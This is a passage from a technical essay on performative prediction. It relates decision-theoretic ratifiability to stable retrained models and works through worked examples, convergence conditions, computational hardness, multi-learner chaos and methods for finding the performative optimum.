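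Other problems have several ratifiable acts, and ratifiability doesn't determine which one to choose. A nice demon rewards the agent for doing what the demon predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, so both acts are ratifiable. Bell and colleagues have a similar game in which the agent's partner uses the same policy as the agent. The reward is 2 if they match on one action, 1 if they match on the other, and 0 if they don't match. Three policies are strongly ratifiable, with expected rewards of 2, 1 and two thirds. The same difficulty arises in forecasting a bank run when forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all be honest.

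Jeffrey gave up the requirement while he was finishing the 1983 edition. Bas van Fraassen had suggested a version of the prisoners' case in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably stop the other too. The act then remains evidence even after the decision, and silence becomes ratifiable, which Jeffrey thought was the wrong answer. Sobel doubts that this story is plausible and offers his own. A man in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He also believes that, if there is any, the screen will flash a message, too fast for him to notice, that will make him go and buy some. Going would therefore be a strong sign that there is popcorn. If he supposes that he has decided to stay, going after all would be a sign that the message had worked, so going looks better. Staying is therefore not ratifiable, but going is. Yet he is nearly sure that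 there is no popcorn, so he should stay in his seat.

Both counterexamples depend on the act carrying evidence beyond the decision. Jeffrey's wording allows this, but Skyrms's formula doesn't, because it holds the probabilities of the states fixed once the agent supposes the decision. Under Skyrms's formula, silence is not ratifiable in van Fraassen's case, and both staying and going are ratifiable in the cinema case. Retraining matches Skyrms's version, so the argument that changed Jeffrey's mind is only a weak objection to performative stability. The problem of choosing among several ratifiable acts remains.

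Skyrms's formula needs a list of states that the acts cannot influence, and anyone who has such a list can simply maximize causal value. He concludes that ratifiability matters more for the questions it raised about equilibrium and deliberation than as a rule for choosing.

### When the data are a consequence of the choice

The comparison with stability breaks down because Skyrms requires that acts cannot influence the states. The table of correspondences treated the data as the state of the world, but the bank's model influences the data. Perdomo and colleagues define $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ causally, as the distribution that results from an intervention that sets the model's parameters to $\theta$. But the bank cannot influence the map $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$, the rule by which borrowers respond.

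Suppose the bank chooses once which model to deploy and will keep it. If the states are specified correctly, the causal value of deploying $\varphi$ is $U(\varphi \mid \theta) = -\mathrm{PR}(\varphi)$, whichever model $\theta$ the bank supposes it will choose. The ratifiable decision is therefore the optimal model, which causal and evidential decision theory both recommend.

The Stanford Encyclopedia has an example that fits the mistake better than Newcomb's problem does. A student reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. The argument has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes, but it is bad because studying makes passing more likely. A bank that picks a model for the next ten years by its fit to current defaults reasons like the student. Two-boxers, by contrast, hold the contents of the box fixed because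 the predictor has already filled it.

### How long a deviation pays

Current data can still be a good guide for a short time, because people take a while to respond. Suppose an agent plays Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem for many rounds, and after each round the predictor's estimate of $p$ moves a tenth of the way to the agent's current policy. An agent that has long taken one box earns 10 a round. If it switches to taking both, it earns 14 in the first round, 13.1 in the second and less in each round after that. It earns more than 10 a round for six rounds, but by round 14 its total since the switch is less than one-boxing would have earned. The original problem has only one round and the predictor has already made its prediction, so the agent never loses the gain from taking both boxes.

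If the agent must either switch for good or not at all, it gains by switching when 13 rounds or fewer remain and loses when more remain. Switching would never help if the predictor adjusted at once, and would always help if the predictor never adjusted. Stability matches ratifiability for a learner whose decisions matter only over a period too short for people to respond.

When a learner refits every night, each refit has consequences on later nights. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a common view among causal decision theorists that a series of choices is rational if each choice in it is. On this view, retraining to a stable model is rational if each refit is. Tonight's borrowers are responding to the bank's past models, so the refit is rational if only tonight counts, but it may not be if later nights count too. In the repeated Newcomb problem, an agent that takes both boxes just once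 gains 4 in that round. It then goes back to one-boxing, but the predictor's estimate takes time to recover, and the agent loses 0.9, 0.81 and so on, for a total of 9. A causal decision theorist who counts the later rounds won't take both boxes even once, unless few rounds remain. Retraining to a stable policy therefore requires giving little weight to later consequences, as well as reasoning causally.

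Caring about future rewards is not enough to make an agent one-box if it shares its reputation with others. Suppose the predictor responds to the average policy of a thousand agents. An agent that takes both boxes once gains almost 5 and loses only about 0.009 later, because nearly all of the loss falls on the other agents. Each agent then does best by two-boxing, but if they all do, each earns 5 instead of 10. A careful self-driving car among thousands of the same make faces the same incentive when it can gain by driving aggressively for a day.

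The maker of the cars is not, because it chooses the policy for all of them and bears the whole cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that causal decision theorists can say something similar about people: before the predictor looks, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking both remains the rational act afterwards. A programmer who writes an agent's policy before the predictor reads the code causes the prediction, so a causal decision theorist in that job would write an agent that takes one box.

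## When retraining oscillates or has nowhere to settle

The case for stable models assumes that one exists and that retraining reaches it. Sometimes no stable model exists, or retraining circles one without reaching it. When there are several, where retraining ends depends on the first model.

### A forecast that is always wrong

Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable model. The model is a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and the outcome is 1 if $\theta$ is less than ½ and 0 otherwise. For instance, $\theta$ could be a student's predicted chance of graduating from a school that tutors only students with predictions below ½, where students graduate if and only if they are tutored.

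Every prediction of ½ or more should then have been 0, and every lower one should have been 1. Starting from 0, retraining alternates between 1 and 0, with the largest possible loss in each round. Predicting ½ is still optimal, with a loss of 0.25.

Cutoffs like this one are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites a study of Wisconsin public schools in which students' chances of graduating jumped at the cutoff for extra help. The harm a jump does depends on its size. If tutoring raised a student's chance only from 45 to 55 per cent, retraining would alternate between those two forecasts, and each would be wrong by ten points. The expected squared loss would be 0.2575, against 0.2475 for a forecast that matched the student's true chance.

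### What guarantees a stable model

Let $G(\theta)$ again be the best fit to the data that $\theta$ produces, so that a stable model is one with $G(\theta) = \theta$. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists under three conditions:

1. The distribution map is ε-sensitive for some $\varepsilon$, however large.
2. The loss is continuous, and convex in the model's parameters.
3. The allowed parameters form a bounded, closed and convex set.

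If the loss is strongly convex, then $G$ is a continuous function, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point, as it does for public forecasts. Unlike the convergence theorem, this result holds for feedback of any strength.

Sensitivity rules out jumps like the school's, where a tiny change in the prediction reverses the outcome, and convexity rules out a best fit that jumps when the data change smoothly. Farina and Perdomo use the loss $1 - (z - \theta)^2$, which is lowest when the model $\theta$ is as far as possible from the outcome $z$. Suppose that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1 and that the outcome always equals the $\theta$ in use. If the model in use is 0.3, the best fit to the resulting data is 1, and if it is 0.8, the best fit is 0. At 0.5, the values 0 and 1 fit equally well and 0.5 fits worst.

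If a model's parameters are bounded, retraining cannot raise them for ever. Suppose a website estimates house prices, and sellers always ask for and get \$1,000 more than the estimate. Each refit raises the estimate by \$1,000, so no estimate is stable. If the site caps its estimates at \$500,000, the cap becomes a stable model, but only because the estimate cannot go higher. A stable model at the edge of the allowed range may therefore depend more on the range than on the population.

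Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) note in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that a stable model may not exist once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ reaches 1. This seems to conflict with the existence theorem, but the house-price example, where the ratio is exactly 1, explains it. When the loss is strongly convex and the map is ε-sensitive, a stable model can fail to exist only if the range of models is unbounded.

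A population's response to a classifier can be smooth even if some individuals respond abruptly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) uses Brouwer's theorem to show that, if the population's response is smooth enough, some model stays unchanged after a gradient step on the data it induces. The result covers populations in which some people do not respond to the classifier.

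### Randomizing over models

A school facing the jump can do better by drawing a model at random for each student. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. As with the randomized Covid forecasts, the school could predict 0.5 for a random half of the students and 0.499 for the rest, so that only the second group gets tutoring and graduates. The mixture's loss is then 0.2505, while predicting 0.5 for everyone would have a loss of 0.25 on the same records, so the mixture is not quite stable. The school can make the difference as small as it likes by moving 0.499 closer to 0.5, but it can't make it zero.

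Retraining on *all* past records, not only the latest, leads to nearly the same mixture. Starting from 0, the predictions are

$$0,\ 1,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac25,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac37, \ldots$$

They close in on ½, and the loss approaches the optimal 0.25.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms* proves a general version. A *no-regret* learner's average loss is, in the long run, no higher than that of the best single model on the same data. If such a learner runs for many rounds and then picks at random among the models it has used, the mixture is approximately stable, whatever the distribution map. As with Perdomo's randomized forecasts, this works because the learner's guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the data. For most standard learners, the theorem needs a convex loss. With Farina and Perdomo's inverted loss, every mixture is at least 0.25 worse than some single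 model.

A stable mixture can be hard to defend to the people it affects. In the example, students with identical records get different predictions at random, and half of them fail to graduate as a result. If the model predicted 0 for everyone, all of them would be tutored and graduate, but the loss would be the highest possible.

### Circling a stable model

Retraining can also miss a stable model that does exist. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is $\beta y \theta$, and deploying $\theta$ produces the outcome $y = \varepsilon\theta$. The decoupled risk is

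$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \varphi) = \varepsilon\beta\,\theta\varphi.$$

If $\theta$ is positive, the best reply is −1, and if it is negative, the best reply is 1. The only stable model is 0, but from any other start retraining alternates between 1 and −1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. This happens because the loss is linear in $\varphi$, so any nonzero slope puts the best fit at one end of the range. The performative risk is $\varepsilon\beta\theta^2$, so the stable model is also optimal, and 1 and −1 are the two worst models.

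The man in Damascus does the same if he retrains. In Bell and colleagues' version of the story, he earns 10 if he avoids Death. If his policy is to stay in Damascus with probability $q$, Death waits there with probability $q$ too. Staying therefore earns him $10(1 - q)$ on average, and fleeing earns him $10q$. Suppose he starts by staying with probability 0.6 and then adopts whichever policy would have earned most.

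| Probability of staying, $q$ | Staying pays | Fleeing pays | The policy earns | Refitting chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | Always flee |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Always stay |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Always flee |

He first switches to fleeing because he expects to earn 6, and he earns nothing. From then on he expects 10 from each switch and still earns nothing. The even mix, which is ratifiable, would earn 5. The resemblance to the linear loss is exact. A candidate policy that stays with probability $r$ would earn

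$$5 - 5\,(2q - 1)(2r - 1)$$

on the current data, which is the linear example with the sign reversed and a constant added.

Refitting to all past records, which helped the school, doesn't help him. Each refit still picks one city for certain, Death foresees it, and he earns nothing. Moving his policy in small steps along the slope of his earnings does help. With a step size of 0.02, his probability of staying goes from 0.6 to 0.56, 0.536 and 0.522, and approaches one half. This contrast fits the guarantees in *The Stability of Online Algorithms*, which require a strongly convex loss for refitting to all past data but only a convex one for gradient steps that shrink over time.

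### Smaller steps

A cycle often means that each refit overshoots. Suppose a navigation service forecasts how many thousands of cars above the usual level a bridge will carry. If it forecasts $\theta$, drivers change their plans and the result is $0.5 - 1.5\theta$. The stable forecast is 0.2. Each time the service retrains on the latest result, its forecast moves to the other side of 0.2 and lands 1.5 times as far away.

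*Damping* means moving only part of the way to the new fit. The table compares plain retraining with three alternatives. The damped forecast averages the old forecast and the new fit. The last two columns show the best fits to the last two sets of results and to all past results.

| Round | Latest result only | Damped by half | Last two results | All past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
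| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.203 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 4 | −0.813 | 0.199 | 0.383 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 1.719 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.198 |

To see when damping works, let $s$ be the slope of the response, here −1.5, and let $w$ be the share of the way that the service moves. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable forecast by

$$1 - w(1 - s).$$

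Here this is $1 - 2.5w$, so any $w$ below 0.8 leads to convergence, and $w = 0.4$ reaches the stable forecast in one round. A service that doesn't know the slope can choose a small $w$, but it will converge more slowly.

Damping cannot help when the slope is above 1, because the multiplier $1 + w(s - 1)$ is then greater than 1 for every positive $w$. In the bank-run example, the slope near the honest forecast of 60 per cent is about 1.2. A forecast of 62 per cent produces a run with probability 62.4 per cent, so retraining moves the forecast further from 60, and damping shortens that step without changing its direction.

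*Regularization* adds a penalty that makes the loss more curved. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a quadratic penalty can make retraining converge when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, and that the resulting model approximately minimizes the performative risk. The penalty also biases the result. Suppose that the navigation service minimizes

$$\tfrac12 (y - \theta)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2.$$

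Each refit now sets the forecast to the latest result divided by $1 + \lambda$. Retraining converges if $\lambda$ is above 0.5, but the forecast it settles on is less than two thirds of the traffic that follows, with both measured from the usual level. With $\lambda = 1$, the forecast settles at 0.143 and the traffic at 0.286. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

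The service can avoid the bias by penalizing a new forecast's distance from the forecast in use instead of from zero. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\varphi - \theta)^2$ on a new forecast $\varphi$, the refit moves the forecast $1/(1 + \lambda)$ of the way to the latest result. This is damping again, and the stable forecast stays at 0.2.

Khorsandi and colleagues study *affine risk minimizers*, methods that retrain on weighted combinations of past datasets. They prove that these methods have the same stable models as plain retraining, so the extra data introduce no bias. They also prove that the known rate for plain retraining is the best possible guarantee, because on some problems it converges no faster. Averaging the last two datasets has a better guaranteed rate, and it is certain to converge for feedback strengths up to about 1.155, while plain retraining can fail above 1.

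The gain is modest because the guarantee covers the worst case. On the bridge, fitting the last two results is enough for the forecasts to converge even at a feedback strength of 1.5, though they approach 0.2 slowly. Averaging models is closely related to averaging datasets. In this example, damping by half amounts to fitting all past results with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, apart from a small share for the starting forecast. No such average with positive weights converges if the slope is above 1.

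### Neural networks

The convergence theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which rules out neural networks. Two networks can have very different parameters but make identical predictions, for example if they have the same internal units in a different order. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore compare models by their predictions rather than their parameters. They assume that the data depend on a model only through its predictions, and that the loss is strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is.

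In exchange, they need a stricter form of sensitivity. If $p$ and $p'$ are the densities of the data under two models, they limit the *χ² divergence*

$$\int \frac{(p'(z) - p(z))^2}{p(z)}\,dz$$

to at most $\varepsilon$ times the average squared difference between the models' predictions. Repeated retraining then converges to a classifier with unique predictions if

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma} < 1,$$

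where $\gamma$ is the curvature of the loss in the predictions, $M$ is its steepest slope, and $C$ limits how much the deployed model can change the mix of cases. For squared error $\tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$ on a yes-or-no outcome, $\gamma$ and $M$ are both 1, so the condition is $C\varepsilon < 1$. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed $C$ from the condition by measuring differences between predictions on the data that the deployed model produces.

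Mofakhami and colleagues show that their theorem fails if the earth mover's distance replaces the χ² divergence. But the χ² divergence is infinite if some cases occur under one model and never under another. The lender from the earlier example breaks the condition, because many people score between 50 and 60 when the cutoff is 51, and nobody does when it is 60.

The paper's example satisfies this condition. A social media platform rejects each post with a probability that depends on the classifier's prediction, and a rejected author changes a few details and tries again. The simulation draws the new details at random from the original data, so every kind of post remains possible.

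The theorem guarantees full convergence only if the set of available prediction functions is convex, meaning that averaging the predictions of any two available networks gives the predictions of a third. Networks of a fixed size generally do not meet this condition, and the theorem then guarantees convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the stable classifier. It also assumes that each retraining finds the best network for the data, which ordinary training does not ensure.

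### When the first model decides

A downward jump in the response, like the school's, can remove every stable forecast, while an upward jump can create extra ones. In a hypothetical case of the self-fulfilling mortality forecasts that Fybish and Susnjak describe, doctors withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient when the forecast risk of death is above 50 per cent. With treatment, 40 per cent of these patients die, and without it, 95 per cent do. A hospital whose first forecast is 50 per cent or lower settles on 40 per cent after one refit, and one whose first forecast is higher settles on 95 per cent.

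Each forecast exactly matches its own hospital's records. The deadly one has the lower squared loss, 0.0475 against 0.24, because its outcomes are easier to predict. The second hospital can discover its mistake only by treating some of these patients despite the forecast.

The first model can matter even without a dramatic jump in outcomes. In the earlier lender example, applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Applicants repay only if they start at 50 or above, and they will raise their score by up to ten points to get a loan. Suppose the lender considers whole-number cutoffs and changes its cutoff only if another would make fewer mistakes on the current scores.

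1. With a cutoff of 50, everyone who starts between 40 and 50 moves up to exactly 50, and none of them repay. A cutoff of 51 would exclude them and lose only the one applicant in a hundred who starts between 50 and 51, so the lender switches.
2. Applicants who start at 41 or above now reach 51, and nine of the ten in a hundred who moved will not repay. The lender switches to 52, and for similar reasons to 53, 54 and 55.
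3. At 55, half of those who moved are creditworthy. Excluding them would cost at least as much as it saved, so the lender stops.

Every cutoff from 55 to 60 is stable. A lender that starts at 50 and keeps retraining moves up to 55, the worst of these, and stays there, making five bad loans per hundred applicants. A lender that starts at 60 also stays where it is but makes no bad loans.

### How hard it can be to find a stable model

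When the feedback is too strong for the convergence theorem, there may be no efficient way to find a stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one is *PPAD-complete* even when the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is only slightly above 1. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for these problems, and computer scientists think one is unlikely to exist.

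One of their arguments is short. Take any continuous function $T$ that maps the allowed models to themselves and has a fixed point that is hard to find. Now imagine a population that responds to $\theta$ with the outcome

$$(1 - \lambda)\theta + \lambda T(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ is small. With squared loss, the best fit is this outcome, so $\theta$ is stable exactly when $T(\theta) = \theta$. The outcome stays close to $\theta$, so the ratio exceeds 1 by at most $\lambda$ times the steepest slope of $T$. Any hard fixed-point problem can therefore appear as a retraining problem with a ratio barely above 1. The catch is that a smaller $\lambda$ makes every model look more nearly stable, so the proof needs a correspondingly small tolerance for error. On their measure, if the tolerance is 0.001, a ratio of about 1.07 is enough.

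Finding a stable model is still hard when the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the parameters. Without limits on the parameters, one could find it by solving a set of linear equations. Limits such as requiring every parameter to lie between 0 and 1 make the problem hard, because one has to work out which limits the stable model's parameters will reach.

They also prove, without relying on any conjecture about computation, that an algorithm may need a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters if it learns about the population only by deploying models and refitting. At a ratio of exactly 1, however, plain retraining can cycle for ever, but a method called Halpern iteration comes within an error of $\delta$ in a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$. It averages each refit with the first model and gives the first model less weight over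 time.

These are worst-case results about populations designed to be difficult. In the simulated credit market, retraining could still work far beyond the theoretical cutoff. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable model in ordinary strategic classification, and suspect it may be easier. The hardness also applies only to finding a single stable model, and a learner that randomizes among models can efficiently find an approximately stable mixture.

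### Several learners and chaos

Adding learners can make a stable system unpredictable. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models several learners that predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price. Each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to that learner's influence, for example its capital. Each learner's model is a set of feature weights that add up to 1. In each round, the learner multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on the slope of the loss and then rescales the weights.

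If no feature is redundant, there is exactly one stable set of models, and it also has the lowest total loss. The learners reach it if their learning rates are small enough. But for any fixed learning rate, enough total influence can produce *Li–Yorke chaos*, even with only two features. There is then an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. A tiny initial difference can therefore lead to quite different forecasts later. Piliouras and Yu show that a single learner with enough influence can also produce this chaos.

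A simple case shows how adding learners destroys stability. Suppose that there are two uncorrelated features with variance 1 that matter equally, so that the stable model gives each a weight of ½, and that all the funds start with the same model. Near the stable model, each round multiplies the distance to it by

$$1 - \eta\,(1 + \Lambda),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Lambda$ is the funds' total influence. If $\eta = 0.1$, the forecasts settle when $\Lambda$ is below 19. Eighteen funds with an influence of 1 each would find the stable model, but with twenty, each correction would overshoot by more than the last error. If the number of funds doubled, all of them would have to roughly halve their learning rates, and no fund controls how fast the others learn.

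*The Stability of Online Algorithms* gives a weaker guarantee that holds for any number of learners. If every learner has no regret, which usually means shrinking its steps over time, then the mixture of all rounds is approximately stable for each of them. Given the prices that occurred, no fund could have lowered its average loss much by using a single model throughout, even if the forecasts never settled.

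## What it takes to learn the performative optimum

A learner can also give up on stable models and minimize the performative risk directly. The tutoring school had an optimal prediction, ½, even though it had no stable one. Finding the optimum is hard because the learner doesn't know the distribution map, and data from one deployed model leave the loss of every other model uncertain.

Suppose a coin forecaster has used the value 0.25 for a long time, and the tosses show a true lean of exactly 0.25. The forecaster then knows that $\mu + 0.25\varepsilon = 0.25$, but not $\mu$ or $\varepsilon$ individually. All four coins in the table would produce these records.

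| Signal $\mu$ | Feedback $\varepsilon$ | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.214 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| 0.175 | 0.3 | 0.438 |

The forecaster can't learn which coin it is by making more tosses with 0.25, however many. Learning that requires data collected under other models, or assumptions about how the coin responds. Such data are hard to collect when people are involved, because a trial has to be large and long enough for them to respond to it. The experiment with randomly careful cars failed for this reason.

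### When the performative risk is convex

If the performative risk is convex, a learner who keeps moving downhill will reach the optimum and can't get stuck elsewhere. With one parameter, the curvature of $\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \theta)$ has three parts:

$$\mathrm{PR}'' = \frac{\partial^2 \mathrm{DPR}}{\partial \varphi^2} + 2\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathrm{DPR}}{\partial \theta\,\partial \varphi} + \frac{\partial^2 \mathrm{DPR}}{\partial \theta^2}.$$

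By the limits from the earlier discussion of optimality, the first part is at least $\gamma$ and the second at least $-2\varepsilon\beta$. Mixture dominance, the condition from that discussion, ensures that the third part, the curvature in the deployed model alone, isn't negative. The total is therefore at least

$$\lambda = \gamma - 2\varepsilon\beta,$$

which is the constant that Miller and colleagues prove for any number of parameters.

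The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gives it as $\beta - 2\varepsilon\gamma$, apparently with the letters swapped. For the coin, the three parts are 2, $-4\varepsilon$ and 0, and their sum matches the performative risk found earlier, but $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the two formulas agree. They differ for the shop if each unit of demand earns twice as much. The loss is then $\tfrac12\theta^2 - 2y\theta$, so $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. If demand is $y = 0.4\theta$, the performative risk is $-0.3\theta^2$, which has a curvature of −0.6. Miller and colleagues' formula gives −0.6, and the survey's gives 1.2, which would wrongly imply that the risk is convex.

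Mixture dominance holds for any loss if the outcome is a coin toss whose probability changes linearly with the parameters, and for any loss that is convex in the data if the data shift linearly. If the loss is *strongly* convex in the data, the performative risk can be convex even when the feedback is strong. On the bridge where traffic was $0.5 - 1.5\theta$, retraining produced ever larger errors. But for the loss $\tfrac12(y - \theta)^2$, the performative risk is $\tfrac12(0.5 - 2.5\theta)^2$, which is convex and has its minimum at the stable forecast, 0.2. Gradient descent on this risk, with small enough steps, would therefore reach 0.2, even though retraining does not.

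### Trying slightly different models

Derivative-free methods, which compare the losses of slightly altered models, need the fewest assumptions about the response but a lot of data. For example, the forecaster could deploy 0.2 and 0.3, on either side of the coin's stable value of 0.25. Their expected losses are 0.194 and 0.184, but the loss on a single toss varies much more than that, so it takes about 4,000 tosses of each for the difference of 0.01 to be twice its standard error. This would show only that the optimum is probably above 0.25. Forecasts further apart would differ more clearly in loss, but the average slope between them may not equal the slope at 0.25.

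With many parameters, a learner that tries one random direction at a time gets only a rough estimate of the slope from each trial, so the amount of data needed grows with the square of the number of parameters.

### Estimating the response

Every deployment produces a whole dataset, and a derivative-free method uses it only to calculate one average loss. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, use more of it. They split the slope of the performative risk into two parts:

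$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{PR}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DPR}}{\partial \varphi} + \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DPR}}{\partial \theta}, \quad \text{both at } \varphi = \theta.$$

Repeated gradient descent uses only the first part of the gradient, which the learner can calculate from current data. To estimate the second part, the effect of the changing data, PerfGD assumes that the data follow a distribution of a known type, such as a normal distribution, and that the model changes only a few of the distribution's features, such as its average.

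1. The learner deploys a few models, using repeated gradient descent, and records the average of the data under each.
2. It divides the changes in the average by the changes in the parameters to estimate the response.
3. It calculates the second part of the slope from this response and the assumed distribution.
4. It takes a step using both parts, deploys the new model and returns to step 2.

Suppose the coin forecaster starts at 0 and takes an ordinary gradient step to 0.1, with a step size of 0.25. The lean rises from 0.2 to 0.22, so the estimated response is $0.02/0.1 = 0.2$. At 0.1, the first part of the slope is −0.24 and the second is −0.04, so the forecaster moves to 0.17. It then moves to 0.219, 0.253 and 0.277, and approaches the optimum, 0.333. Repeated gradient descent would have approached 0.25 instead.

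Izzo and colleagues' theorem assumes that the performative risk is convex. Their error bound also shows why the step size is hard to choose. If the steps are too short, successive datasets differ so little that sampling noise hides how the data respond to the model. If they are too long, the estimate misses changes in that response between one model and the next. The method also needs at least one past deployment per model parameter, which would be hard to arrange for a model with thousands of parameters.

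In their simulated spam filter, PerfGD's performative loss was about 9 per cent lower than repeated gradient descent's. In a simulated regression where the stable and optimal models were far apart, it was less than a tenth as large. Both simulations used normal distributions, as the method assumes. In the later test on Taiwanese bankruptcies, where outcomes could jump, PerfGD did no better than retraining. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) adapts the method to populations that respond slowly.

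If the data respond linearly to the model, the learner can estimate the response once and then search for the optimum in simulation. Miller and colleagues' two-stage method assumes that each case is $z = z_0 + A\theta$, where $z_0$ is what the case would have been without feedback and $A$ is an unknown matrix. The simulated credit applicants, who changed their features in proportion to the model's coefficients, fit this assumption. The learner deploys random models and estimates $A$ by least squares. It then deploys the model with all parameters at zero to collect examples of $z_0$. With the estimate of $A$ and these examples, it can simulate the data that any model would produce, and it picks the model with the lowest simulated risk.

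The coin's response is linear too, so a forecaster who makes 4,000 tosses with $\theta = 0$ and 4,000 with $\theta = 0.5$ can estimate the optimum with a standard error of about 0.015. With the same number of tosses, the derivative-free forecaster learned only which way to move $\theta$.

Sometimes a model's predictions change people's outcomes but not their features. Let $q(x, p)$ be the probability of the outcome for a person with features $x$ who receives the forecast $p$. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that once the learner has estimated $q$, it can build the optimal model directly by giving each person the forecast with the lowest expected loss. For the coin with $X = +1$, this gives the 83.3 per cent found earlier.

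The estimate of $q$ has to be accurate even for forecasts that people with given features have never received. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if a bank's model always gives the same forecast to applicants with the same features, the bank's records may not show whether the features or the forecast led to a default. To separate the two effects, the bank could randomize some forecasts, or sort applicants into a few interest bands so that nearly identical people on either side of a boundary pay different rates. In both cases, it has to store the forecasts along with the outcomes.

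### Ruling out models without deploying them

A learner who knows neither the form of the response nor whether the performative risk is convex can still use a limit on the sensitivity. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, start from research on *bandits*, problems in which a gambler learns which slot machine pays best by playing them. An ordinary bandit method learns only the payoff of the machine it played. After deploying $\theta$, a performative learner can also calculate $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \varphi)$, the loss of any other model $\varphi$ on the same data. Deploying $\varphi$ would move the data by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta - \varphi\rVert$, so

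$$\lvert \mathrm{PR}(\varphi) - \mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \varphi) \rvert \le L\varepsilon\lVert \theta - \varphi \rVert,$$

where $L$ again bounds how fast the loss changes with the data.

Suppose the coin forecaster knows that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.2 and keeps $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5, so that $L = 1$. After deploying 0.25 for many tosses, the forecaster knows that another value $\varphi$ would have a loss of $0.1875 + (\varphi - 0.25)^2$ on these tosses. The feedback could lower this loss by at most $0.2\,\lvert\varphi - 0.25\rvert$. Any value more than 0.2 away from 0.25 must therefore be worse than 0.25, so the forecaster can rule out everything below 0.05 or above 0.45 without trying it. If the forecaster deploys 0.4 next, the two datasets together are enough to rule out every value from 0.4 up, as well as those from 0.24 to 0.26, which include the stable value 0.25.

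Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm repeats this in phases. In each phase it halves the tolerated error and spreads trial models over the range that could still contain the optimum. It spaces them by the tolerated error divided by $L\varepsilon$, and skips any whose whole neighbourhood has been ruled out. The spacing widens as feedback weakens, until a single model is enough when there is no feedback.

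They measure the cost of the search by its *performative regret*, which adds up how far each deployed model's performative risk is above the optimum. After $T$ deployments it is at most about

$$\sqrt{T} + T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}\,(L\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term comes from sampling error and remains even if the data don't respond. The second is the cost of learning how they respond. The number $d$, called the zooming dimension, is at most the number of parameters, and it is smaller when few models come close to the optimum. Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per deployment, whose second term shrinks like $T^{-1/(d+2)}$. Halving that term takes 8 times as many deployments if $d = 1$, and 4,096 times as many if $d = 10$.

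The learner must know $L$ and an upper bound on $\varepsilon$, which is usually unknown. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) develops methods that don't need either value in advance. Jagadeesan and colleagues also have a version for linear responses, which deploys the model that would be best if the response were as favourable as the data allow. This version doesn't require a convex performative risk either.

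The table shows roughly how much data or how many deployments each guarantee requires to come within $\Delta$ of the lowest performative risk for a model with $d$ parameters. It omits constants and logarithmic factors and takes the zooming dimension to be $d$. PerfGD is missing because its theorem covers only one-parameter models.

| Method | Main assumption | Requirement | With $d = 5$, $\Delta = 0.1$ |
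|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Linear response, strongly convex risk | $d/\Delta$ cases | 50 |
| Derivative-free | Convex risk | $d^2/\Delta^2$ cases | 2,500 |
| Confidence bounds, linear version | Linear response | $d^2/\Delta^2$ deployments | 2,500 |
| Confidence bounds, general version | Known limit on sensitivity | $1/\Delta^{d+2}$ deployments | 10,000,000 |

The last figure is a worst case, but no bank could deploy even 2,500 models in a reasonable time. The two-stage method's 50 cases come from about 50 different models, but if the learner assumes a linear response, far fewer models with more cases each would be enough.

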